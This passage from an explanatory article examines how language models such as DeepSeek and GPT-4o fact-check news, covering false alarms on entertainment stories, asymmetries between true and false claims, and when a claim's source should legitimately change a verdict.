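Lai then tried different prompts. In the most successful one, Lai told the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge only the article's specific claims. Lai ran this prompt and the original one on the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake. Rerunning the original prompt changed 94 of the verdicts to "real". The new prompt corrected 77 of the remaining 155, or about half.

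DeepSeek caught about the same share of fake entertainment articles with the new prompt (53.9%) as with the original (51.3%), so the new prompt did not simply make it call more articles real. The new prompt also reduced the false alarms without supplying any new facts, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain those false alarms.

However, the true improvement is probably smaller than half. A third run with the original prompt would also have corrected some of the 155, and Lai did not measure how many. Lai also did not run the new prompt on the 1,172 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek had judged correctly, where it could have caused new errors. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected 3 of 33 false alarms but turned 7 correct verdicts into errors.

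Lai also read the models' stated reasons for 85 false alarms. In 34% of them, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and in 25% it treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable. Another 7% showed both patterns, and the rest showed neither. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts.

### Are true claims easier to judge?

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, found that GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. They had GPT-4o and GLM-4 write news reports from prompts with deliberate errors, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, and split the reports into 1,337 separate claims. These are GPT-4o's results on the 697 claims from its own reports:

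| Claims | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, from memory | 86.7% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| False, from memory | 38.7% | 5.5% | 55.8% |
| True, with web search | 67.9% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| False, with web search | 71.6% | 12.8% | 15.6% |

When GPT-4o judged claims from memory, it was right about more than twice as large a share of the true claims as of the false ones. It rarely called a false claim true, so nearly all of the difference comes from claims on which it gave no verdict. Declining to give a verdict is reasonable when a claim describes an event that never happened, since the model's training text is unlikely to mention the event. Yao and colleagues likewise suggest that true claims are better represented in training data.

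With web search, the difference disappeared. GPT-4o judged many more false claims correctly but did worse on true ones, and Yao and colleagues traced most of its wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results. When the search found nothing, GPT-4o still often gave a verdict. The researchers suspect that the empty list of results prompted it to guess "false", which is likely to be right here because 76% of the claims were false.

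A model's lack of information can thus affect its results differently depending on which answers a test allows. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined the internal activity of 16 open models. They found that the signals for "true" and "false" are not mirror images, and that a third signal marks statements the model has no basis for judging, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In the test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o could leave such claims undecided. Lai's prompt allowed only "real" or "fake", so a model with no information about a celebrity's divorce still had to choose, and "fake" counted as a false alarm.

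### Telling a lean from a lack of ability

Which verdict a model favours varies with the model and the test. In the test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o leaned towards "true" when it answered from memory, calling 12% of the false claims true but only 3% of the true claims false. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned strongly towards "false or misleading" on VeriTaS, while LLaMA-13B called nearly every summary in FactCC consistent.

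Measuring a lean requires both true and false items, because a model that always answers "real" looks perfect on real articles alone and hopeless on fake ones alone. Lai's main comparison has this problem because it contains no fake hard news. DeepSeek's results on entertainment are known for both kinds of article, but its results on hard news could be completed in very different ways. The last column is invented for the two hard-news rows:

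| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Real articles called fake | Fake articles called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 17.5% | 51.3% |
| Hard news, first possibility | 7.4% | 30% |
| Hard news, second possibility | 7.4% | 75% |

In the first case, DeepSeek simply labels entertainment stories fake more readily, so it also catches more fakes. In the second, it is much better at judging hard news, with a balanced accuracy of 84% compared with 67% for entertainment. A publisher of genuine celebrity news faces the same false alarms either way. A new prompt or a stricter threshold for calling a story fake might correct the tendency to say "fake", while poor judgement would require better evidence.

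### When should a source count?

*Science Advances* published the study of source framing in November 2025. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale called language models "useful assistants, but never judges". A press release on idw, a German science news service, advised users to ask the same question with and without a source and to treat a changed result as a likely sign of bias.

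The source of a claim is often good evidence about whether it is true, and human fact-checkers treat it that way. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives fact-checking agents written guidance based on human expertise, including a four-level ranking of sources by reliability. An agent that followed this ranking should sometimes change its verdict when the source changes, and the test in the press release would wrongly flag this as bias.

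Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a source justifies:

odds after hearing the source = odds before × (chance the source says this if it is true / chance the source says this if it is false)

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to the claim that the footbridge at Tarnbeck opened in 1931. If the town archive is nine times as likely to give that date when the date is right as when it is wrong, its statement should raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A statement from a speaker who is equally likely to give the date whether or not it is right should leave the estimate at 50%. If other evidence puts the odds at 999 to 1 against 1931, the archive's statement should only reduce them to 111 to 1 against. A shift in the model's estimate is therefore a bias if the source carries no information about the claim, or if the model gives that information too much or too little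 weight.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that could test the second kind of error. In one, a note credits a wrong answer to a "verified source". In another, the user claims to be an expert and suggests the same wrong answer. Following the verified source is reasonable if the model doesn't know the answer, but a mistake if it has strong grounds for a different one. The paper separates deference to a source from agreement with a user, and uses further controls because the two prompts also differ in wording and position.

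A changed verdict is also correct when the claim is about who said something. Similar words from another person do not prove that a quotation is genuine, and Pavlíček and colleagues built this rule into their system.

By this standard, the mathematics grades are the clearest case of bias. Everything needed to check a solution is on the page, so a student's ethnicity should have no effect, and any change in the grade beyond the model's normal instability is an error. The same applies to essays graded on their text. A model's name may indicate how well it usually writes, but a judge who can read a 200-word blog post has little need of the name.

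An author's nationality is also no reason to agree or disagree with an argument about Taiwan. If DeepSeek R1 was judging whether the opinion was typical of a Chinese author, it was not rating what it had been asked to rate. This could be different for factual claims, since a country's residents may know more about local events than foreigners.

The persona in *ConsistencyAI* is the audience, not a source, so it carries no information about whether a fact is true. A model can still reasonably use it to choose simpler words or more relevant facts. The answers would be biased if they presented the same claim as true to some listeners and false to others, or if they left out facts that some listeners needed. A similarity score can't detect either problem.

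Genre is the hardest case. If celebrity stories are more often false than other news, there is some reason for a model that sees only the text to judge them false more readily, though it will then wrongly flag more of the genuine ones. Lai argues that models may instead be reproducing journalists' old habit of ranking entertainment news as less legitimate. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to test models on real and fake articles from both genres, and compare how readily each model judges stories of each kind false with how often such stories turn out to be false. Even if genre is a good reason for doubt, strong evidence about a particular story should outweigh it. In 2009 the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.
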